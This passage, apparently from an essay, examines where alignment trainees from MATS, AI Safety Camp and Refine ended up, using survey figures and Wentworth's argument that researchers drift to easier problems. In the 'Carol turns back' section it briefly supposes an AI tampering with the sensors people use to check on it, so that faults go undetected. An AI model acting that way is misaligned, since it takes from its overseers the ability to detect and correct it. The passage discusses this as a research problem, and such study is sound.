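In the dialogue that Bird Concept and colleagues published, Kwa recalled that nobody else on Soares's team had more than a year and a half of research experience when they started, and that many had only done MATS. Barnett had a master's degree in physics. By September 2023, Hebbar and Gillen wanted to continue with conceptual research, and Barnett was undecided. As far as Kwa knew, MIRI wasn't hiring anyone else for the kind of theory they had been doing.

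Those plans are a poor guide to where they are now. When MATS followed up with a different group of trainees five months after their extension, few had exactly the job they had named as their first or second choice.

Harwood is the clearest case of a camp producing an agency theorist. His doctorate at University College London was about feedback loops in quantum mechanics, and according to Dovetail he became interested in agent foundations during the 2024 camp. Within about a year he was helping to run a research group in the subject. Altair, who led Harwood's camp team, reached this work without a degree, having dropped out of college twice.

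Kolb came back to AI Safety Camp in 2025 to lead the follow-up to Gillen's project. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* says projects from the 2025 edition led to papers, further grants and full-time jobs in AI safety, but gives no totals.

In summer 2022, Treutlein worked on theory with Evan Hubinger at MATS. Afterwards he published a paper on how to reward honest predictions when a prediction can affect what happens. For example, if a respected forecaster predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the prediction come true. A forecaster who is paid only for accuracy might then prefer self-fulfilling predictions. Treutlein went on to doctoral study at CHAI, and since 2024 he has worked on alignment stress-testing at Anthropic.

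The table shows a 2026 position for seven of the fifteen people, and two of those seven clearly still work on agency theory. These counts don't show how many theorists stay, because someone who quietly went back to an old job would be much harder to find. Larsen and Treutlein are easy to trace because MATS features them on its home page, and Altair and Harwood because they advertise for fellows.

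### The five from Refine

Refine had only five participants, few enough to follow them all, at least for a while. In a retrospective that Conjecture published, Adam Shimi counted none of them as a success because none had developed a radically new research agenda by the end. He still expected most or all of them to make relevant contributions to the field.

Leake came closest to what Shimi had wanted. After Refine, Leake founded Orthogonal, an organisation for research on agent foundations. Leake explained in *Orthogonal* that the organisation largely shared MIRI's view of the danger from AI and wanted to discuss its research and strategy with MIRI. It also planned to be cautious about publishing ideas that might help people build more capable AI, and considered unlisted posts a reasonable default. This caution may be wise, but it makes Orthogonal's progress harder for outsiders to judge.

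Gietelink Oldenziel stayed close to theory too, and helped organise ILIAD, a conference on theoretical approaches to alignment.

Linsefors went back to running AI Safety Camp, and in spring 2026 she was one of AFFINE's mentors. Shimi thought one participant had found an opportunity in field-building. This may have been Linsefors, but he gave no names.

Bricman moved into evaluating what AI systems can do. At a company called Straumli AI, he worked on how to test a language model for dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out a biological attack, without publishing that knowledge. Ordinary public benchmarks come with an answer key that anyone can read. In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) proposed publishing only a cryptographic hash of each correct answer. The hash is a string of characters computed from the answer, and it is extremely difficult to work back from it to the answer. Anyone can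 hash the model's answer and check whether the hashes match, but someone who doesn't already know the answer can't simply look it up.

The method is weak when an answer is easy to guess, because an attacker can hash millions of likely answers in advance and look for a match. Bricman analysed this kind of attack and others that become possible as language models improve. Straumli later received $400,000 for a project he led on measuring how well AI agents can carry out cyberattacks, according to Open Philanthropy's *Straumli LLM Cyberoffense Benchmark*.

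Bricman's change of subject may have been smaller than it looks. In August 2022 he wrote a post, which LessWrong lists among Refine's output, about benchmarking alignment proposals against scenarios in which AI causes harm. He was already interested in tests, though of proposals rather than AI systems.

Chin went into governance. He is a founding member of the AI Standards Lab, which turns research on AI into text for technical standards, including those that support the EU's AI Act. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Chin Ze Shen* also lists him as a research affiliate. He works out step by step how advanced AI could cause harm and checks whether existing standards would prevent it. He did similar work for more than a decade as a reservoir engineer, analysing uncertainty and managing risk. The engineer's way of thinking that hindered him at Refine seems to suit his present job.

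All five went on to work in or around AI safety, which fits Shimi's looser prediction much better than his formal result. It is hard to tell how much of this Refine caused, since some of them had worked on alignment before they came.

### Figures for whole programmes

MATS and AI Safety Camp have published figures for much larger groups, but none of these figures separ
theory from other research. The table includes three sets from MATS and two from Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp's organisers commissioned.

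| Source | Whom it covered | Who answered | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | About 157 people from the first four cohorts | 72 | 78% doing alignment research, 1.4% in capabilities, 68% had published |
| MATS extension, spring 2024 | 36 trainees | 16 at the end, 18 five months later | About 75% published, 61% full-time in AI safety |
| MATS survey, third quarter of 2025 | Not stated | 123 | 50% to over 80% at AI safety organisations, depending on the cohort |
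| Arb Research's survey | 249 camp participants | 24 | 17 worked in AI safety or had a side project in it |
| Arb Research's tracking | 101 people from the fourth to sixth camps | No survey needed | 21 published on AI for the first time |

The 78% in the 2024 survey is 56 of the 72 people who answered. Of those 56, 35 had a job or internship in alignment and 21 were doing research independently. Only 46% of the people MATS could have counted replied, so the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others were still in alignment, to 90%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left a field are usually less willing to fill in a survey about it.

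Capabilities work means making AI systems more powerful, and some people in AI safety think it increases the danger. The 1.4% figure represents one person. MATS later said in a correction that three former trainees from these cohorts had chosen capabilities, but two replied too late to be counted. Including those two, the share would be 3 out of 74, or 4%. Two of the three worked on pretraining at Anthropic, one of them partly on alignment. The third was at a start-up incubator and described the work as improving AI safety. Respondents chose their own category, so someone else in the same job might have answered "alignment".

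The latest survey is harder to interpret. According to its written summary, between 50% and over 80% of respondents, depending on the cohort, reported working at an AI safety organisation. But in the accompanying figures, which cover 106 people, the share ranges from 83% to 100% and is about 95% overall. In the same figures, about 81% of these people work at leading AI companies. The two groups must overlap heavily, perhaps because someone on Anthropic's safety staff counts in both, but the analysis doesn't define them clearly enough to tell. It also gives no separate figure for capabilities work.

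About 64% of the 106 respondents to that survey reported publishing something after MATS. The share was 75% in one of the cohorts from early 2025 and 33% to 40% in the two most recent cohorts, who had had less time to finish anything. MATS says the survey attracted mostly engaged and successful people, so these results are best treated as an upper limit.

MATS said on its home page in summer 2026 that 80% of its former trainees were working in AI alignment, transparency and security. It gave roughly the same figure when recruiting for its summer 2026 cohort, and added that about 10% had co-founded AI safety start-ups. MATS had trained 446 people by then. MATS doesn't explain on either page how it worked out these percentages, whether it left out people it couldn't reach, or how long after the programme it checked.

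### The spring 2024 extension

The 75% publication rate comes from the extension that ran from April to July 2024, and MATS counted blog posts and published code as well as papers. MATS gave two different accounts of how many trainees wrote peer-reviewed papers. In one place, it said 57% of those who published had work accepted at a conference, which would be about 43% of all the trainees. Elsewhere, it said 57% of the whole cohort had published a peer-reviewed paper.

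It's also unclear which trainees the figure covers. Of the 36 trainees, only 16 answered the survey at the end and 18 took part in the follow-up. MATS doesn't say whether it looked up the publications of the other 18. If it didn't, the figure may leave out the people who had least to report.

None of the trainees dropped out. Roughly equal numbers thought they had done worse than they had hoped, about as well, or better.

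By December 2024, 11 of the 18 people in the follow-up were working full-time on AI safety, 4 were doing some related work and 3 were unemployed. Six were independent researchers and 4 were doing doctorates, so some of the 11 must have depended on grants or university funding instead of a salary from a safety organisation. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a leading AI company and done so, although one person had taken a technical job outside safety at such a company. It considered the trainees' unemployment a partial failure of its own support and planned to offer more career coaching.

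These trainees came from the winter 2023–24 cohort, in which Vanessa Kosoy had the only agent foundations stream. If 3 of the cohort's 63 trainees had been agency theorists and all three had left AI safety, the share who stayed would have fallen by less than five percentage points, and if they had switched to interpretability, the share wouldn't have changed.

### How many researchers did the camp produce?

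Arb Research tried to find out how many people became AI safety researchers because of AI Safety Camp. This was a harder question than the one MATS tried to answer, because it required more than counting participants who later worked in the field.

Arb started with 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which were all online and long enough ago for later work to have appeared. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but had published something since, not counting the camp project and anything that grew out of it. Arb then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, because they might have entered AI safety anyway. That left 8 people, or 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly changed careers after attending.

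In the survey, by contrast, 4 of the 24 people who replied said the camp had been pivotal in getting them into alignment research, and 8 said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. If it was pivotal for none of those who didn't reply, those 4 would be 1.6% of all 249 participants.

Estimates of the camp's success rate were 21%, 8% or under 2%, depending on the method. Arb considered 5% to 10% most plausible and was about 70% confident in that range. Arb's main investigator, Sam Holton, had expected to find almost no clear examples of people whose careers the camp had changed, and was surprised by how many there were. Holton had no ties to the camp, but Arb's two directors had attended it and the camp's organisers commented on a draft. Arb could not assess how good the new researchers' work was.

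Arb did not describe any of its leading examples as an agency theorist. Fabien Roger had gone to Redwood Research, Alex Mallen to EleutherAI and Lucius Bushnaq to Apollo Research. The organisers' own list shows that participants had found nearly 50 jobs, internships, scholarships and founders' roles since 2018, of which only one, an internship, was at MIRI.

Applicants who can get into MATS are more likely to find work in AI safety whatever training they receive, so these figures don't show that MATS trains people better than the camp does. A commenter on Arb's assessment recalled that the 2018 camp accepted about 80% of applicants, while MATS accepted roughly 3% in 2023.

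AI Safety Camp and MATS also share some of their successes, because some researchers trained at both. Another commenter left a job, spent four months studying and working on a camp project, attended two rounds of MATS and then did about a year of independent research with grant money.

### What alumni pages leave out

In summer 2026, MATS's home page had testimonials from 13 former trainees, all of them enthusiastic. Several had founded organisations, including Marius Hobbhahn, who started Apollo Research and said it would almost certainly not exist without MATS. A reader can't tell from these testimonials how the other 500 or so trainees fared. One respondent to the 2024 survey said that MATS had been slightly negative for them overall, had made them feel they had no place in the AI safety community and had slowed their involvement.

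Even a complete list of careers wouldn't show what a programme had caused. MATS selects people who are already interested in AI safety and often already good at research, and many would have found another way in. When MATS asked former trainees about this in 2024, 78% said a publication of theirs possibly or probably would not have happened without the programme, but only 8% said MATS had made its quality much higher. People are not very good at judging what they would otherwise have done, and those who enjoyed a programme may be quick to say it "possibly" made a difference.

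Success is also hard to define for agency theorists. The programme may have saved someone years if they discover in three months that they dislike theory and are much better at policy. Someone else may stay in theory for a decade and prove nothing useful. Chin's work on standards and Bricman's on testing could both reduce the danger from AI, even if neither of them works on agent foundations again.

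It can also be hard to say who has left the field. MIRI was its original home, but Naci Cankaya, who trained there through MATS, works on verifying that countries keep agreements about AI. Jesse Hoogland co-organised conferences on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how systems learn, and now runs Timaeus, which uses it to study how neural networks develop during training. This is theoretical AI safety research, but not agent foundations.

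One person in the 2024 survey was trying to work out how to break neural networks into parts. They hoped this would allow interpretability research to start properly, which would then allow agent foundations to start properly, and that agent foundations would do the same for alignment. Anyone counting agency theorists would probably leave this person out.

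## Do short programmes push people away from theory?

One of the seven mentors at MATS was an agency theorist in summer 2022, compared with two of a hundred in summer 2026. Adding mentors in other subjects could have caused this drop in share without MATS losing any theorists. But John Wentworth, the one theorist in 2022, thinks that newcomers who start on the hardest problems in alignment tend to leave the field's core questions or drift towards easier ones, and that funders mostly support people working on easier problems.

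### Theory's share of the places

The table compares the number of agency theorists mentoring in each cohort with the total number of mentors. It omits cohorts where either number is missing. The totals don't show how many trainees each theorist had, so the last column assumes each had the cohort's average.

| Cohort | All mentors | Agency theorists | Share | Their trainees (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
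| Summer 2022 | 7 | 1 | 14% | 4 |
| Winter 2022–23 | 17 | 3 | 18% | 10 |
| Summer 2023 | 15 | 1 | 7% | 4 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 20 | 1 | 5% | 3 |
| Summer 2026 | 100 | 2 | 2% | 2 |

The count for winter 2022–23 would rise to five, or 29%, if Richard Ngo and Andrew Critch both mentored, as *SERI MATS Program* led applicants to expect.

MATS had only seven mentors in 2022, so each one accounted for 14 percentage points, and the counts are more informative than the early shares. Between the summers of 2022 and 2026, the number of agency theorists mentoring at MATS rose from one to two, while the number of mentors in other subjects rose from 6 to 98. To keep theory at one mentor in seven, MATS would have needed 14 agency theorists in summer 2026, and it isn't clear that 14 wanted trainees.

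The theory track at MATS covers much more than agency theory. MATS describes the track's methods as largely pen, paper and proof, and in autumn 2026 it included agent foundations, the theory of interpretability (how to understand what happens inside a neural network) and AI welfare. But one stream, on singular learning theory, was for people willing to run machine-learning experiments. Another worked on hardening AI systems against attack, partly by building better benchmarks. A third aimed to improve how groups of people reason, and its mentor usually wanted someone who could develop software or manage a product. Counting everyone in the track would greatly overstate how many people were learning agency theory.

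Interpretability took up far more of MATS than agency theory did. In winter 2023–24, when Vanessa Kosoy was the only agency theorist mentoring, 52% of the final presentations were about interpretability. According to MATS, Neel Nanda alone had worked with about 60 MATS trainees by summer 2026. That is more than twice the table's estimate for all the agency theorists combined.

Rocket and colleagues thought interpretability's share of places was too large and planned to reduce it. But they didn't promise the freed places to theorists, and the new kind of mentor they said they would support was in AI governance. They also worried about accidentally steering the whole field. MATS was training about 60 people at once, and they estimated that there were about 500 technical AI safety researchers, so one unbalanced cohort could noticeably change what the field worked on.

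Theory's small share is partly deliberate. After the summer 2023 cohort, MATS described itself as primarily a programme for "prosaic" alignment, which means making AI safe with methods similar to those already used to build it. It supported more speculative agendas mainly as a hedge. The experts who advise it on choosing mentors have similar priorities. Of those described in *MATS mentor selection*, six worked on AI control or red-teaming, six on interpretability, and three on cooperative AI, agent foundations or value alignment, with some advisors counted in more than one group. Three may be enough for such a small area of research, but a theorist who wants to mentor probably has to persuade several experimental researchers.

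*AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Pranjal Garg, December 2026) covers the projects and mentor streams that four programmes, MATS, AI Safety Camp, SPAR and Pivotal, had listed publicly. Garg, who had been applying for places himself, labelled each with its research themes. He sees every project as a senior researcher's bet on what the next researchers should learn.

A count of streams by topic measures what mentors offer, which may differ from what trainees would choose. Theory's share also depends heavily on whether streams like the Alignment Research Center's count as theory, interpretability or both.

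### Alice has nothing to show, and Bob does

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth borrows the old joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers are "streetlighting", or choosing problems because they are easy rather than because solving them would help humanity survive. He takes this as his starting point, refers doubtful readers to other essays, and sets out to explain how it happened.

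His main answer is selection. In his example, two newcomers, Alice and Bob, each spend a few months in a programme or on a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check. She learns why the problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which two AIs argue and a person judges who is right. He gets some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him.

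This can happen even if nobody thinks Bob's problem is more important, because his progress is easier to measure than its effect on humanity's survival.

Differences in success rates can compound over repeated funding decisions. Suppose 100 people start on a hard problem and 100 on an easy one. At each decision, 30% of those on the hard problem have something to show, compared with 80% of those on the easy one, and everyone else leaves. After one decision, 30 people remain on the hard problem and 80 on the easy one. After three, about 3 and 51 remain. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how short programmes could shift people towards easier problems even if the teaching were neutral. Someone who goes from ten weeks at MATS to a six-month extension and then applies for a grant faces two such decisions in less than a year.

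MATS's page for its winter 2022–23 cohort features eight papers by trainees. Seven mainly report experiments on AI systems, and MATS lists them with between 22 and 757 citations each. The eighth, the paper on honest predictions that Johannes Treutlein co-wrote, is mostly theory and has 11. None of the eight is about agent foundations, although three agency theorists mentored that winter. Experimenters have many more colleagues to cite them, so citation counts are a poor way to compare the two kinds of work, but the counts might still impress a busy funder.

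About a year after that cohort, Kosoy wrote that her trainees' most impressive work was still unpublished, but that one of them had a long-term position working on her agenda. Slow publication did not push every trainee out of theory, at least where a senior theorist knew the work and could vouch for it.

Some of the people who replied to Wentworth described the pressure from their own experience. One, who had quit alignment research, complained that funders wanted tangible results in a few narrow areas. This person had burned out trying to get things done, and thought funders should back promising people long enough for many small failures to add up to something. Another thought that almost all junior researchers keep grinding out papers for longer than they should. This person was happier after stopping, and would have stopped sooner without the need for short grants that required visible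 progress. These accounts are direct evidence that the incentive exists, but not of how often it moves someone out of theory, because people with a grievance are more likely to join such a discussion.

Wentworth thinks AI companies apply a similar filter to ideas. He imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to build very powerful AI and also needs a safety strategy. One respected thinker says alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. Another has a view that, interpreted loosely, might permit it. The chief executive adopts the second view, which shifts further in favour of racing as it spreads through the company. If Wentworth is right, this also affects trainees, since AI companies employ many safety researchers.

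### Carol turns back

Wentworth also meets researchers who stay in the field but avoid its hard parts, which selection can't explain. He illustrates this with a third newcomer, Carol, who is working on the same problem as Alice. She notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. In extreme cases nobody could detect that anything was wrong, so nobody could fix the fault and try again, and the signals used to train the AI would be useless. Carol wonders whether she could solve the problem without relying on the sensors at all, but she sees nowhere to start and within seconds goes back to something easier.

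Wentworth calls this flinching away, and thinks people justify it afterwards. Carol might make a simplifying assumption and insist that the problem is impossible without it. She might say that solving an easier version is useful progress, or that near-term AI systems will solve the rest. Most often, he thinks, she never asks whether her work helps with very powerful AI, because the people around her treat it as useful. As evidence, he mentions a workshop where people had to plan complete solutions to levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* before making a move. Participants apparently kept making convenient assumptions and declaring the levels impossible without them.

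The puzzle game has known solutions, so an observer can tell when someone has given up on a level too soon. In alignment, nobody knows whether Carol gave up on a solvable problem or sensibly avoided a hopeless one. Wentworth also says that a person who is flinching can always find another rationalisation. That may be true, but it makes his diagnosis very hard to refute, since any reason Carol gives could count as a rationalisation.

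He mostly blames recruitment, because he doubts that short training can teach people to see a way into the hard problems. He would recruit more people like those he met at ILIAD, the theory conference that Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel helped organise, most of whom did see a way in. He would also have them form a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that their peers would encourage work on the hard problems.

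This makes him less critical of programmes like MATS than he first appears. In his story, Alice is right to leave because she has no traction. Another two years would help her only if she could learn enough in that time. The commenter who wanted slower funding drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same pressure, and thought that graduates in many technical subjects could do this work and that critical thinking mattered more than technical fluency.

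Alice and Bob also needn't represent theory and experiment. Someone can study debate with pen and paper, and Wentworth says that people other than theorists also make progress on hard problems. His argument is relevant to agency theory mainly because the field's results come slowly and its questions often start out vague.

### Objections to the streetlight

Gietelink Oldenziel was flattered by the praise for ILIAD but didn't want the conference to become a weapon in what he called a culture war over alignment. He thinks theoretical research is neglected and may be crucial, but he found the dismissal of mainstream work unfair. He was excited by sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a neural network's activity into interpretable parts, and considered research on debate vitally important. He wrote that demonstrations of frightening AI behaviour may not be deep science but probably influence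 policy far more than a long conceptual essay does. He could also imagine theory arriving too late or failing while prosaic methods worked. He feared that, in the meantime, contempt for the mainstream would make it harder to win support for agent foundations.

He quoted Adam Shai, who now helps run a theory stream at MATS. Shai thought people who disagree with the mainstream have to show that their approach is better. He valued experiments partly because they stop researchers from fooling themselves with beautiful ideas, and he warned dissenters against settling into the role of outsiders who talk about interesting things but make no real progress.

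Others replied that even if prosaic research is valuable, the next newcomer could do more good elsewhere, because so many people already do it. One commenter thought Wentworth was right to worry that it would get harder to attract people and money to theory as the mainstream grew. Another had explained to tens or hundreds of newcomers what they saw as fatal obstacles to alignment, and found that almost all of them went on to do research that failed to address those obstacles. Gietelink Oldenziel insisted that people doing such research understood the difficulties very well, but the commenter didn't believe him.

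Two later reviews of Wentworth's essay on LessWrong were also split. One reviewer gave it −4 points, arguing that much of what he calls streetlighting is just sensible attention to which problems people can solve. The reviewer repeated a point by Leo Gao, another commenter, that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, yet a few people still do good work. The reviewer also pointed out that the field was growing every year, as were many approaches to agent foundations within it, and thought most of the essay reflected Wentworth's personal taste for physics-like research.

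The other reviewer gave it +4 and found its account of flinching and its criticism of recruitment insightful, but doubted that researchers must always confront the central problem directly. They thought that people with good enough taste can do excellent work by following their curiosity, and that alignment might progress better as a science than as an attempt to solve one enormous problem.

Both objections in the negative review are compatible with the selection model. Wentworth says in the essay that easy problems could be the right ones under his model, so someone can accept the story of Alice and Bob and still approve of Bob getting the money. Gao's point can also hold even if incentives are bad, but it is less reassuring for agency theory than for a large field. If only one research project in twenty is good, a field with 500 researchers can still produce plenty of good work, but a programme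 with three theory trainees may produce none for years.

### Too few mentors, or too little to show?

A simpler explanation, which doesn't depend on selection or flinching, is that few agency theorists mentored at MATS, so few people learned agency theory there. Most of the jobs were in other kinds of research, so some of the people who did learn it later moved to other work. One person who advises newcomers guesses that over 80% of full-time AI safety researchers do empirical work.

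Experimental trainees can also meet their future employers during the programme. In one large stream, researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations pitch projects at the start, and trainees have about a week to try some out before choosing. MATS says that people in this stream often end up working at such organisations. Agency theorists have had fewer potential employers. MIRI was once the obvious one, but it later took up technical governance, as Alice did. MIRI's change of focus would fit Wentworth's story if its researchers had lost hope of solving the technical problem, but it also left trainees who wanted to do theory there with one fewer potential employer.

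A shortage of mentors is enough to explain the falling share in the table, because it limits how many people can start. It doesn't explain what happened to them afterwards. Over several years the two explanations also become harder to separate, since someone who leaves theory in 2023 for lack of results can't mentor anyone in 2026. A critic of MATS described a hypothetical field with 10,000 interpretability researchers and 10 in agent foundations. If a programme asked employers in that field whom to train, most would say interpretability researchers, whatever had originally caused the imbalance.

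Application data could show where the shortage begins. MATS (2026) counted about 2,200 applicants for the summer 2026 cohort. If dozens of capable people applied for each place with Demski or Ngo, mentors were scarce. If the two struggled to fill their places, Wentworth's complaint about recruitment would look much stronger. For the first time, MATS reviewed that cohort's applications centrally before streams made their choices, so a fair count of capable applicants would have to include any promising theorists rejected at that stage.

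Testing the selection model would require knowing who left theory and what results they had when their funding came up for renewal. Comparing theorists with experimenters wouldn't help much, because experimenters get results sooner and also have more jobs open to them. A better test would compare agency theorists with one another, since they all face the same job market. Some start from a precise theorem, as Santiago Cifuentes did, while others first have to work out what to prove, as Alex Altair's camp team did. If people with projects like Cifuentes's stayed in theory far more often than equally able people with projects like Altair's, Wentworth's model would be hard to dismiss. If both groups left at the same rate, a shortage of jobs would be the better explanation.

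MATS could also randomly assign six-month or twelve-month extensions to theorists who would accept either. If those given twelve months were more likely to be working on the same hard problem two years later, frequent funding decisions would probably be part of the reason theorists leave such problems.

To test whether trainees flinch from hard problems, reviewers could compare the problem in each trainee's research plan with the one in the final work, without knowing which document came first. If the final problems were generally easier, that would support Wentworth's view, although some trainees would have simplified their projects for good reasons.

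Existing career records are not detailed enough for this. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* introduces a dataset of more than 600 AI safety fellows, over 200 of them from MATS. It suggests using the data to measure what share still work in AI safety one, two or three years later. Alice and Bob would both count as successes on that measure, because technical governance is part of AI safety. The dataset would need to record what each person worked on at the start and later.

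Even then, there are very few theorists to study, as the table implies only about two dozen trainees over five cohorts. If someone traced all of them and found that half had stayed in theory, the 95% margin of error on the underlying rate would be about plus or minus 20 percentage points. If twelve had well-defined projects and twelve did not, the margin on the difference between the two groups would be about 40 points.
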